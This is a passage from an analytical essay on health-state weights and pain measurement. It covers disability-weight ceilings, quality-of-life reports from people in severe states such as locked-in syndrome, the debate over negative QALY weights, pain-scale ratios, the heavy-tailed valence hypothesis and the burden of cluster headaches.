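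The 2015 paper also tested the effect of duration. Some respondents imagined that both people would have their conditions for a week, and others that both would have them for life. The two sets of results correlated at 0.98, which supports using the same order and spacing of conditions for short and long illnesses. It does not show that each week of a lifelong illness is as bad as having the same illness for only a week, because the two people being compared always had their conditions for the same length of time.

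### An upper limit built into the method

The researchers needed another question to convert the paired choices into weights between 0 and 1. It asked which of two health programmes had produced the greater benefit to the population's health. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) gives the numbers for the European survey, which copied the earlier online one. One programme had prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness. The other had prevented 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 people from getting a non-fatal but lifelong illness.

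If the two programmes seem equally good when the second one helps n people, the illness has a weight of roughly 1,000/n. The values of n offered in the question correspond to weights from 0.1 to 0.67. Someone who thinks the illness is worse than death will choose the second programme every time, and the analyst will learn only that the person's weight is above 0.67. All four weights in the table above are higher than 0.67, so they depend on a statistical model to extend the scale beyond the range of the question.

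The model has its own ceiling. The researchers fitted the results of the paired choices to a logit scale, which they then converted into weights with the formula

weight = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is the position of a state on the logit scale. A state at z = 2 has a weight of 0.88, one at z = 4 has a weight of 0.98, and one at z = 8 has a weight of 0.9997. However far down the scale respondents place a state, its weight stays below 1.

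Suppose captors will torture a prisoner for ten years and then kill him. At the highest weight in the current set, about 0.78, the torture counts as a loss of 7.8 healthy years, while killing him at the start counts as a loss of ten. Any weight below 1 gives the same order, so under these weights a quick death always counts as a greater loss than a life of torture. The same is true when the victims are all of humanity.

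The evidence for the whole conversion is also weak. In the European survey, raising the number of people helped from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made the second programme far more attractive, but the share choosing it rose by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. The severity of the illness also made little difference. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that many people were answering at random. In Japan, 37,318 people answered the same kind of question, and the share choosing each programme stayed near 50 percent whatever the illness.

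Both teams therefore fell back on the earlier global results to set their scales, and the Dutch researchers used the 2015 weights. The conversion in all these studies comes from one version of the 2010–11 online survey, which asked about 30 illnesses. The respondents were volunteers, and 93 percent had some higher education. The household surveys left the question out, so it is unknown whether people in Bangladesh or Tanzania would weigh illness against death as the online respondents did. In the 2015 paper, Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the scale depends on a small number of responses and that new methods may be needed.

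### Dying with and without pain relief

The weights for the last stage of a terminal illness show how little pain can matter on this scale. The survey described one patient who regularly takes strong medication to avoid constant pain, and another who is in constant pain. The 2015 weights are 0.540 for the state with medication and 0.569 for the state without it. A year of relief from constant pain therefore counts for 0.029 healthy years, or less than 11 days. If the state without medication had a weight of 2 (equivalent to a QALY weight of −1), the same relief would count for about 50 times as much.

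The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and in two of the surveys it has the opposite sign.

| Survey | With medication | Without medication |
|---|---|---|
| Global, 2012 | 0.508 | 0.519 |
| Global, 2015 | 0.540 | 0.569 |
| Four European countries, 2015 | 0.515 | 0.588 |
| Japan, 2021 | 0.589 | 0.537 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | 0.540 | 0.499 |

Respondents probably judged which person was healthier, as they were asked to, since few people can believe that dying patients are better off without pain relief. Someone who needs strong drugs to keep pain away does not seem much healthier than someone in pain, and may even seem sicker.

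The small gap still affects policy analysis. *Cost-effective interventions for breast cancer, cervical cancer, and colorectal cancer*, a study from a World Health Organization programme, estimated weights for untreated patients at earlier stages of cancer. It multiplied the weight for diagnosis and first treatment, 0.294 in the 2012 set, by the ratio of the two terminal weights. With the 2012 figures, that ratio is 1.02, so going without treatment raises the weight only to 0.300.

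*Health and happiness research topics—Part 2* suggests that the descriptions may distort the two terminal weights and that a quick improvement may be possible. The developers generally answer such complaints by saying that the weights measure loss of health, not welfare. In the 2012 paper, Salomon and colleagues argue that the same illness can damage a person's welfare more in a country without disability insurance, so a measure of health should be easier to compare across societies. They add that public policy and international law give health a special status. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has also defended measuring health itself. Many people who become disabled adapt to their disability, and a pure measure of wellbeing might assign no value to curing someone who has fully adapted.

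This is a reasonable defence of the weights as a tool for health ministries. It also justifies the upper limit of 1 on a scale of health, though not on a scale of suffering, because a dead person has no health left to lose. But if we accept the defence, we can't read the weights as measures of intensity. In the European survey, trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder that causes attacks of severe facial pain, has a weight of 0.068, while haemorrhoids have a weight of 0.109. And a dying patient in constant pain could find every remaining day worse than being dead, even though the weight for that condition is 0.569.

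## What people living in severe states report

Most of the weights described so far come from people who imagined an illness, and people who have the illness often rate their lives much higher. Schneider describes a Swedish study that asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health by time trade-off. The worst of the 243 EQ-5D states was valued at 0.34, compared with −0.594 in the British value set of the 1990s. A year in that state is therefore worth about four months of full health by the Swedish figure, while by the British figure it cancels out about seven months of full health.

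Some of this gap may come from the method. The ordinary time trade-off cannot record an answer below 0. People confined to bed in extreme pain also rarely answer population surveys, so the Swedish figure for the worst state probably relies heavily on people in milder states.

### Swedes with weights below zero

In *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) looked for people whose health scored below zero, or worse than dead, on the British value set, and checked how they felt. They had sent a postal questionnaire about chronic pain to 10,000 people aged 65 or over in two Swedish municipalities. It included the EQ-5D and several questions about happiness and satisfaction. Two thirds replied, giving 6,611 usable responses. Of these respondents, 115 (1.8 percent) scored below zero. Their average age was 81, and two thirds were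 women.

About 45 percent of the 115 people called themselves happy or fairly happy. A similar share said their lives were at least quite satisfactory, and fewer than 15 percent were very dissatisfied.

These people were not asked whether they would rather be dead, although that is the question in the paper's subtitle. A satisfaction scale has no point that marks death, and a dissatisfied person may still want to live. The happiness question offered only "happy", "fairly happy" and "not so happy", so the 55 percent who chose the last answer could include both the mildly discontented and the desperate. As a group, the 115 did worse than the other respondents on every measure. Bernfort and colleagues take this as a sign that the value set tracks wellbeing but may be set at the wrong level. That would be a serious fault in a comparison with extinction, because the level determines which lives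 fall below zero.

Women and the oldest residents were the most likely to have a negative weight and the least likely to reply, so the survey probably missed some of the people in the worst condition. Those who did reply may also have found poor health easier to accept because of their age, and a 30-year-old with the same EQ-5D answers as a contented 81-year-old might be miserable. In *Are all health gains equally important?*, most Dutch respondents considered mild health problems acceptable from age 70, but most severe problems acceptable only from 90.

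### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. The condition can seem worse to healthy people than anything the EQ-5D describes. *A new method for valuing health* reports that 18 of 76 respondents never preferred immediate death to any EQ-5D state they saw. When the researchers asked these 18 whether any health problem would make them prefer death, 14 could think of none, and the other four described conditions that included locked-in syndrome.

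Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Of these, 91 replied and 65 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. Each person rated their present wellbeing on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. Forty-seven of the 65 (72 percent) rated it 0 or higher, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4, close to the worst they could remember. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

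The analysis covers only 39 percent of the people invited. The happy share among everyone invited would be 28 percent if all the others were unhappy and 89 percent if they were all happy. Several facts suggest that the true share is below 72 percent. The 26 people who replied but skipped key questions about their quality of life had more physical pain than the 65 in the analysis. Members of a patients' association are likely to be in stable condition with some social support, and about 70 percent of this sample had recovered some movement in their limbs. Respondents also needed a helper to pass on their answers, which may have discouraged complaints.

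The zero on this scale lies midway between the best and worst times of a person's own life, so someone at −2 might still be glad to be alive. High ratings are not easy to interpret either, because only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

People who had lived with the syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, but Bruno and colleagues point out that the same pattern would appear if unhappy patients died sooner. Following the same people over time is a better test of adaptation. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) compared the same 39 patients in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to a summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation, and Their Implications for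 Well-Being*. A change in who answered can't explain this result, but the comparison includes only people who survived the six years and took part twice.

### Hospital patients judging states they were not in

Serious illness does not by itself make people more optimistic about severe states. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) interviewed 180 patients aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease at a Philadelphia hospital. The patients rated each of several states as worse than death, equal to it, or a little, somewhat or much better. Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) gives approximate figures for the states that most patients rated no better than death, and Albert's *Worse than death?...Dependence* (2016) gives the figure for the others.

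| State | Rated equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| Bladder and bowel incontinence | About 70% |
| Depending on a breathing machine | About 70% |
| Unable to get out of bed | About 70% |
| Confused all the time | About 60% |
| Depending on a feeding tube | About 55% |
| Needing care around the clock | Over 50% |
| Constant moderate pain, using a wheelchair, or being housebound | Under 15% each |

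Rubin explains in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?* that most of these patients were not in the states they rated, so they too were mostly imagining them. They seem to have dreaded dependence and loss of control more than pain, at least when the pain was moderate.

The sample excluded anyone with a recorded limit on life-sustaining treatment, and so left out patients who had already decided to refuse a ventilator or resuscitation. Including them would probably have raised the percentages. The sample also left out patients who were too confused or too ill for an interview, some of whom could have described these states from experience.

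Rubin does not believe that most people with incontinence would choose to die, and advised against taking the data too literally. In the same news report, *Health states worse than death* (2016), Albert Wu of Johns Hopkins University called the percentages misleadingly high and the rating scale too simple. Wu would have used a time trade-off or a standard gamble. Either would have made patients consider what they would give up to avoid a state, whereas a rating scale lets them call it "worse than death" without considering any sacrifice.

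### Why patients and the public disagree

Because patients adapt, the values the public assigns to long illnesses are too low. Patients who adapt have better lives than they had at first, and healthy people often fail to foresee this. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy majority had let go of needs and values from their former lives and found new ones. But a survey taken years later misses the period before patients adapted. Suppose a person's first two years in a state are each worth −0.5 and the next eighteen are each worth 0.6. An interviewer in year eight will record 0.6, although the average over the twenty years is 0.49. If the illness lasted only two years, the public's low value could be closer to the truth.

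The public also tends to give health states lower values because of what Rubin calls a focusing effect. People asked about incontinence may concentrate on it and forget how much of life would stay the same. Respondents can also add troubles that the description does not mention. Some of the Philadelphia patients, for example, may have pictured incontinence as part of a general decline. *Does context matter?* shows how much imagined circumstances can lower values. In Britain, the share of EQ-5D-5L states that the public valued below death rose from 12.2 to 24.6 percent when respondents imagined having three months to live with limited support. The share rose from 15.5 to 32.5 percent in Australia and from 5.3 to 14.7 percent in Ireland.

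Patients' ratings can be too high if illness changes how they use the scale. Someone who has spent years among people with the same injury may rate their life 7 out of 10, meaning good for a person in that condition. Before the injury, they might have rated the same experience a 3. Psychologists call this response shift. Bruno and colleagues tried to limit it by tying the ends of their scale to each person's memories of the best and worst periods of their life, but memories can also be biased. People with paraplegia may remember their past as happier than it was, which would lower their present ratings. If the first months of locked-in syndrome were the worst period of someone's life, almost anything later would look good by comparison. Asking patients how many years of life they would give up to be healthy would avoid some of these problems, and Bernfort and colleagues say that measuring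 the gap would require this method.

Deaths and missing answers also make patients' averages too high. Imagine that 100 people enter a state. Fifty value it at 0.6 and fifty at −0.4, and nobody changes their mind. The average is 0.1. If forty of the unhappy people die or become unable to answer, the average among the remaining sixty is 0.43. A researcher who compared new patients with long-term ones would see a rise that looks like adaptation.

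These biases are hard to estimate, but they do not account for all the reported happiness. Even if everyone missing from the French analysis was unhappy, more than a quarter of those invited were happy with a condition that some healthy people consider worse than death. The reports of the 18 unhappy patients deserve equal weight, and an average across the two groups would not accurately describe either.

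### Whether negative weights are ableist

Schneider uses the gap to argue that health services should stop using weights below zero. Under such weights, ten extra years for Alice, from the earlier example, would count as a loss even though she wants to live. Schneider grants that lowered expectations may inflate patients' ratings, but thinks it absurd to tell someone who finds life worth living that they are mistaken and would be better off dead. The people who supplied the weights also said what they would want for themselves, and were never asked who should receive treatment. Schneider argues that if some of them did want other people to die sooner, a health service should ignore that wish as it would ignore a racist one.

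The effect can be hard to see because analysts average the weights of a whole group. In Schneider's example, a treatment costs an extra £38,000 per patient and adds ten years of life, and the health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY. For two patients with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the cost is £12,667 per QALY, so the service approves the treatment. When Alice joins them with a weight of −0.1, the cost rises to about £22,800 per QALY and all three lose the treatment. If Alice's weight were 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY, just within the limit.

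Most of the increase remains even with Alice at 0, so Schneider's remedy would only partly solve the problem. Low positive weights can also penalise longer life, especially when care is expensive. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* compares hypothetical treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. A treatment that delayed both disability and death had a lower estimated value than one that delayed only disability, because the extra years included time in states with low weights and high costs.

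The best reply to Schneider is that negative weights also help people in terrible states by giving more value to their relief, which Schneider concedes. On the old British scale, moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year gains 1.59 QALYs. If the lowest weight were 0, the gain would be only 1 QALY, or 37 percent less. That would disadvantage people who are suffering badly and want treatment.

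A health service could try to keep both advantages by using negative weights for relief but never counting extra years as a loss. This leads to contradictions. Suppose one treatment adds ten years at a weight of −0.5, which the service counts as 0, and a second treatment raises those years to a weight of 0, for a total gain of 5 QALYs. A single treatment that added ten years at a weight of 0 would gain nothing, although the patient would end up with the same life.

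Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, describe a similar difficulty in the wider debate about QALYs and disability. Doctors can save only one of two patients. They can give Alice (not Schneider's Alice) 45 years of life with blindness, or give Beth either 60 years with blindness or 35 years in full health. Choosing Alice's 45 years over Beth's 60 seems wrong because Beth would gain more of the same kind of life. Giving Beth the 60 years seems wrong because she would prefer the 35 healthy ones. But choosing Beth's 35 healthy years over Alice's 45 seems to discriminate against blind people. Each option therefore seems worse than one of the others, so none is best. Beckstead and Ord conclude that QALYs are more plausible than their critics allow. Davies (2019), in *Bursting bubbles?*, agrees that there is a problem but does not think the principle against discrimination is to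 blame.

Much of Schneider's case depends on the patient's right to refuse. If a health service offers Alice ten more years that she does not want, she can refuse them, so the offer does little harm. Victims of a catastrophe who could neither escape nor die would not have this protection. Schneider's argument is about who may judge another person's life, so it does not settle how bad a life can be.

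### Pain that nobody relieves

The best evidence that people adapt comes from those who have lost movement, speech or independence. Extreme pain without relief may be different. People with paralysis can adapt by turning to other activities and relationships, but severe pain can make it hard to sleep, think or pay attention to anything else.

The *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 25 of 51 respondents reported pain, which affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. Most of them had not told clinical staff about it. Eighteen were receiving treatment, which they described as moderately effective. The survey suggests that pain still matters to people after years of living with a disability, but it does not show whether people adapt to pain.

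We can learn little about endless pain from other groups in pain. Schneider cites a study of 2,073 people waiting for hip replacements, of whom 18.9 percent had a weight below zero. The operation could relieve their pain, and hoping for that relief may have made the pain easier to bear.

Healthy people's opinions about severe pain and severe disability are not very different. *Life-Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 5,373 older Americans who had considered life-prolonging treatment in cases of severe disability and severe pain. Sixty-nine percent would refuse it in both cases, and only 5.3 percent would accept it with severe disability but not with severe pain. If many of them underestimate how well they would adapt to disability, they could be making the same mistake about pain, or they could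 be wrong only about disability.

Doctors see more of the worst cases. In *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia*, every doctor interviewed could think of patients who had seemed worse off than dead, and many had felt relief when a patient died. But even people who see severe illness up close can misjudge what it is like for the patient. In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note that patients with the syndrome report a better quality of life than relatives and caregivers tend to assume.

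The locked-in patients' reports are therefore a good reason to raise the public's values for paralysis, but not to raise the values for extreme pain by the same amount. People in extreme pain may be unable to answer a survey, and those who can may have had some relief.

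## Pain scales and the claim that the worst pain is many times worse

People who have been through extreme pain can rate it afterwards, usually by a method far simpler than a trade-off interview. They choose a number from 0, for no pain, to 10, for the worst pain imaginable. The number is meant to describe only the pain, not their opinions about dependence or death. But the ratings only put pains in order, so if someone rates a toothache 5 and a burn 10, the burn may have been twice as bad or two hundred times as bad. Some researchers believe that differences in intensity near the top of the scale are very large. If they are right, a year of agony could be far worse than the health values described so far suggest.

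### From a mark on a line to a health value

*Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested three common pain scales. On the numerical rating scale, a patient picks a whole number from 0 to 10. On a visual analogue scale, the patient marks a point on a line with no words along it. The general labelled magnitude scale is a line with unevenly spaced words beside it, such as "weak" and "strong". "Strong" is only about a third of the way up, which leaves more room for extreme sensations.

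Richardson and Hawthorne's respondents marked the position of death on a similar line for whole states of health. If d is that mark and s the mark for any other state, the value of the state is

u = (s − d)/(100 − d)

If death is placed at 10, the survey median, a state at 40 has a value of 0.33 and the worst imaginable state has a value of −0.11. Moving death to 50 lowers these values to −0.2 and −1. The whole scale therefore depends on where respondents place death, which none of them has experienced.

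People also tend to avoid the ends of a line and spread their answers over the rest. Someone who rates five minor ailments may use most of the line for them. If torture is added to the list, the ratings for the ailments have to be squeezed together near the bottom, although none of the ailments is any milder than before. The line also limits ratios. If a broken leg is rated 30 out of 100, nothing can be rated more than about 3.3 times as bad.

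### Power laws

Magnitude estimation removes this limit because it has no highest number. The experimenter calls one stimulus 10, and a person who finds the next one three times as strong calls it 30. In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that such answers follow a power law, y = axᵇ, where x is the physical strength of the stimulus and y is how strong it feels. For electric shock the exponent b is about 3.5, so a tenfold increase in current feels roughly 3,000 times as strong.

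Wallenstein and colleagues (1980) could not control the intensity of pain from an illness, so they numbered eight verbal descriptions of pain from 1 to 8 and fitted power curves to the intensity that patients assigned to each. The curve was y = 1.19x²·¹⁴ for cancer pain and y = 0.99x²·⁹⁹ for pain after surgery.

| Description | x | y, cancer pain | y, pain after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
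| Just noticeable | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Weak | 3 | 12 | 26 |
| Mild | 4 | 23 | 62 |
| Moderate | 5 | 37 | 122 |
| Strong | 6 | 55 | 210 |
| Severe | 7 | 77 | 333 |
| Excruciating | 8 | 102 | 496 |

The exponents depend on how the researchers numbered the words, because x is only a word's place in a list. Numbering the words from 0 instead of 1 would have made the exponent for cancer pain about 1.5 with the same patient answers, and numbering them 1, 5, 12, 23 and so on would have made the curve a straight line. Both exponents are well above 1, but they reflect the choice of words as much as pain, so they don't show that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity.

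This objection doesn't apply to the ratios between the y values, because they don't depend on how anyone numbers the words. On these curves, excruciating pain is 8 or 19 times as intense as weak pain, but only 3 or 4 times as intense as moderate pain. These differences are fairly modest, though cancer and surgical patients with access to painkillers may not have had the worst pain in mind.

The ratio between two pains grows quickly as the milder one approaches zero. In older experiments with heated surfaces between 43°C and 51°C, people judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest. Among the people Garagnani and colleagues tested, heat began to hurt at about 45°C on average. Many people may therefore have felt hardly any pain from the mildest stimulus in the older experiments, and even a moderate pain could be thousands of times as intense as that.

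Choices about how long to endure pain provide a check that does not rely on anyone's numbers for intensity. Carvalho and colleagues (2014) asked women during labour or soon after delivery to choose between shorter, more intense pain and longer, milder pain. The women preferred two hours at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. If each hour at a given level is equally bad, a 10 was more than twice as bad as a 5 for them, and a 9 was more than nine times as bad as a 1. The ordinary pain scale therefore seems to understate differences near the top, either because people rate severe pains too close together or because they dread them out of proportion. But the choices give only minimum ratios, and some women may have wanted to avoid the most intense pain regardless of how long it lasted.

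Other time trade-off studies produce ratios that vary with how the questions are asked. In a study of back pain by Lai and colleagues (2005), the loss from severe pain was about 12 times the loss from mild pain. Wetherington and colleagues (2014) used a similar method with chronic pain patients. When patients answered on paper, the loss per year was 0.26 of a healthy year for severe pain and 0.04 for mild pain, a ratio of 6.5. Face-to-face interviews gave 0.27 and 0.16, a ratio of 1.7.

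### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

The boldest claims about extreme pain come from the Qualia Research Institute, a small group that studies consciousness. Its *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) proposes that people report pain on something like a logarithmic scale, on which each extra point multiplies the intensity. Part of the evidence is how the makers of pain scales describe them. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him, rated honeybees 2, harvester ants 3 and bullet ants 4, and said that one sting at each level was equivalent to ten at the level below. The KIP scale for cluster headaches, which cause attacks of severe pain behind one eye, is also logarithmic but rises much more slowly. A 10 on it is ten times as intense as a 5, while a five-point difference under Schmidt's rule would be a factor of 100,000.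 Both rules describe how their makers want people to use the numbers, and neither is a measurement.

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy turned the idea into a claim that surveys could test. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They propose that the most intense pains people can feel are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, that the same is true of pleasures, and that such extremes are common enough to matter for policy. On the rival view, which they call constrained valence, the range is no more than tenfold, or experiences outside that range are extremely rare.

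They list five tests. If the hypothesis is true, people with varied lives should say that their worst pain was more than 100 times as intense as their mildest. The gap between intense and average experiences should be wider than the gap between average and mild ones. The worst experience should often be much more intense than the second worst. A heavy-tailed distribution should fit people's experiences better than a normal one. People who try to imagine the extremes should describe an enormous range.

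Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tried the third and fourth tests in an online pilot in 2019. They paid each participant $1.75 and kept 97 people after removing 13 who were probably bots or joking. Participants wrote about their most intense pain and pleasure, scored their top experiences on a slider from 0 to 10, and then said how many times as intense the top one was as the second. These are the results for the 77 people who gave clear answers on each topic.

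| Most intense compared with second most intense | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle half of answers | 1.5 to 5.0 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Mean ratio | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Highest answer kept | 50 | 99 |

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy get from a ratio of two to a hundredfold range by supposing that each experience is about twice as intense as the next most intense one. They say that about six doublings would be enough, though six doublings make only 64, so it would take nearly seven. But in a typical heavy-tailed distribution, the ratios shrink further down the ranking. If the worst experience is typically twice as intense as the second, the second is only about 1.4 times as intense as the third, and the third about 1.3 times as intense as the fourth. Reaching a hundredfold range would then take dozens or hundreds of experiences. Most adults have had that many pains, so the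 hypothesis could still be true, but the pilot supports it less directly than it would if the doublings continued.

The fourth test has a similar weakness. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which has a heavier tail. The lognormal simulation matched the real answers better. But they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. The comparison therefore shows that the answers were lopsided, with many small ratios and a few large ones, but it is weak evidence about whether pain spans two orders of magnitude.

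### Measurement or emphasis

Some participants may have used numbers loosely when comparing pains, as people do when they call a film a hundred times better than its sequel. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge this concern. They excluded six answers that put the ratio at 100 or more, five about pain and one about pleasure. In a 2022 draft, the average ratio for pain was above 100,000. With about a hundred participants, a single answer of ten million could produce that average.

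Other answers suggest that some respondents were confused. Three people said their worst pain was zero times as bad as their second worst, and eight said "one time" although they had given the two pains different scores. Another twelve had scored their second-worst pain above their worst.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that they designed the survey to count against their own hypothesis. Participants used the slider first, so anyone who wanted to be consistent would have calculated a small ratio from their two scores. The median scores were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of 1.2, but 86 percent of participants gave a larger ratio for pain than their own scores implied. Either a compressed scale or a habit of exaggeration would produce this mismatch between the slider and the question.

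Their plans for a larger survey would help to separate emphasis from compression. They suggest asking people whether they tend to exaggerate, testing them on ratios that researchers can check, and varying the order of the questions. If people who say "ten times" about a twofold difference in weight also give the highest ratios for pain, emphasis is probably the explanation. The choices of the women in labour are some evidence that compression is real, because picking a longer pain over a shorter one is less likely to be exaggeration than stating a ratio.

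Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also suggest a compromise, which they call a kink. People may use the scale fairly evenly up to 8 or 9, then fit another factor of ten or more into the last point or two. This would explain why ordinary wellbeing scores give sensible statistical results while the extremes seem to exceed the scale. They recommend that analysts check whether their conclusions would change if the step from 8 to 10 were as large as the step from 0 to 8. This check is reasonable but modest, because it would make a 10 only twice as bad as an 8.

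A deeper objection is that "a hundred times as intense" may have no meaning beyond a choice of units. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer with a thought experiment in which pain rises very slowly from nothing and the participant reports every just noticeable increase. If the hypothesis is true, they argue, the participant will count more steps before losing consciousness or ceasing to notice any change. The number of steps would be a fact about the person and not about units, but converting steps to intensity requires knowing how much each step increases the pain. If every step adds the same amount, a pain 100 steps up is 100 times as bad as a pain one step up. In *Review of Log Scales*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) instead proposes in outline that every step multiplies the pain by a fixed number, which he does not specify. If that number were 1.05, a pain 100 steps up would be about 125 times as bad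 as a pain one step up, and a pain 200 steps up about 16,000 times as bad. Counting steps cannot decide between the two rules. Gómez-Emilsson concedes in the review that the exact quantities will keep a margin of error, but maintains that the general picture is right.

The philosopher Michael Plant argues that because sensations use energy, natural selection should make pain only as intense as it needs to be to change behaviour. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond that several sources of pain may occasionally coincide, and that a nervous system able to register them all would need a lot of spare range. Neither argument includes a numerical estimate of how much worse the worst pain is.

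Even proof that the worst pain is a hundred times as bad as the mildest would not show how extreme suffering compares with extinction, because it compares pain only with milder pain. Suppose that a day of the worst pain is 1,000 times as bad as a day with a faint itch. That day cancels out 100 good days if a good day is worth as much as 10 itchy days are bad, but only two if a good day is worth as much as 500 itchy days are bad. The hypothesis also applies to pleasure, so the lives lost in an extinction might contain moments of great value that a 0 to 10 scale understates.

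### Cluster headaches

Cluster headaches are the best-documented candidate for the worst pain humans experience. Attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours and can come several times a day for weeks. *Non-Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a clinical practice guideline, reports that the condition has driven 55 percent of patients to consider suicide.

Burish and colleagues asked 1,604 cluster headache patients to rate the pain of their headaches and of other painful conditions they had had. *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* (Parra, 2024) reports the results. Cluster headache averaged 9.7 out of 10, and 72 percent of patients rated it 10. Labour averaged 7.2, kidney stones 6.9, gunshot wounds 6.0, migraine 5.4 and broken bones 5.2.

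The order is convincing because each person had experienced the conditions they compared, although only 25 had been shot, while 868 had broken a bone. But the ratings rely on memories of a whole illness, and Parra notes that diaries kept during attacks give different figures. Patients may also have defined 10 as the pain of their own headaches and rated everything else below it.

The difference in intensity between two pain ratings depends on a rule that nobody has measured. If each extra point multiplies the pain by a constant, how many times worse the higher-rated pain is depends heavily on that constant.

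| Rule | Cluster headache compared with labour | Cluster headache compared with migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Points taken at face value | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Each point multiplies by 2 | 6 times | 20 times |
| Each point multiplies by 2.72 | 12 times | 74 times |
| Each point multiplies by 6 | 88 times | 2,200 times |

In later work, Parra used *e* (about 2.72) as an illustration and called the choice arbitrary. Parra picked 6 because at that value the world's total burden of cluster headache overtakes that of migraine, a much more common illness. According to Parra, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have privately suggested a central estimate of about four orders of magnitude for the whole pain scale, with a range from two to eight, so the highest estimate is a million times the lowest.

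We can report the burden without choosing a rule by counting only time above a threshold. Parra first estimated that people spend about 5 million days a year in cluster headache pain of at least 9 out of 10. Parra later lowered the estimate to about 3.1 million days, with a range from 0.7 to 11 million, mainly because the assumed share of severe attacks changed. The lower estimate equals roughly 8,600 years of pain every year. The burden-of-disease scale caps weights at 1, so this pain would count for at most 8,600 lost years of healthy life. If each year of pain counted as a hundred lost healthy years, the total would be 860,000.

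The Global Burden of Disease study does not list cluster headache separately. According to *Most painful condition known to mankind*, an account of a headache conference, Mario Peres, president-elect of the International Headache Society, has proposed a separate entry. This would make the condition visible in the study, but the ceiling on disability weights would still apply.

### Four levels without weights

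The Welfare Footprint Institute, which measures the suffering of farmed animals, also prefers counting time to adding up intensities. It sorts pain into four levels by what the pain does to behaviour and attention. "Pain" here includes fear, hunger and other unpleasant states. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories* defines the levels with criteria such as these:

| Level | Effect on behaviour | Attention to the pain | Relief |
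|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | Routine and play continue | Easy to ignore most of the time | Drugs have no expected effect |
| Hurtful | Routine continues, but less often or less well | Possible to ignore with distraction | Ordinary drugs and doses work |
| Disabling | Most activity and enjoyment stop | Continuous, with very brief breaks | Needs stronger drugs or higher doses |
| Excruciating | Escape from pain replaces everything else | Total | May need anaesthesia |

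The highest level covers severe burns and scalding, which people will willingly tolerate for only seconds. Many people at this level would rather take their own lives than go on. These criteria work better than a number out of ten for animals that can't speak, but they only rank pains and don't show how many times worse one is than another.

Attempts to weight the levels of pain have produced a wide range of ratios. The institute's researchers once read Wallenstein's curves as evidence that disabling pain might be 94 to 496 times as bad as annoying pain. But they had compared the top of the list with the bottom, which is no pain at all. If annoying pain corresponds to "weak", the same curves give a ratio between 8 and 19. There are no data for excruciating pain, so in an example the researchers assumed it was 10 to 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. Under that assumption, an animal that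 spent ten minutes at each of the four levels would have suffered the equivalent of 1.8 to 167 hours of disabling pain, and the ten excruciating minutes would account for at least 90 percent of the total.

The Welfare Footprint Institute reports time at each level of pain separately, mainly because the weights for combining the levels are orders of magnitude more uncertain than its estimates of how long a pain lasts and how many animals feel it. A single total would therefore mostly reflect a guess about the weights. The institute adds that a total hides what the animals went through, and that it is unclear whether mild pain in many animals can be as bad as agony in a few. The weights might also differ between species or change as a pain goes on.

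When a decision needs a comparison anyway, the institute calculates the weight that would change the decision, then asks whether that weight is believable. One example concerns a chicken that suffers about 70 seconds of excruciating pain at slaughter because of weak electrical stunning.

| Longer harm | Time in pain | How much worse excruciating pain must be for the 70 seconds to match it |
|---|---|---|
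| Average lameness in fast-growing chickens, disabling pain only | 193,068 seconds | About 2,800 times |
| The same, with hurtful pain counted equally | 998,532 seconds | About 14,000 times |
| Chronic hunger in breeding birds, disabling and hurtful pain | 22 million seconds | About 315,000 times |

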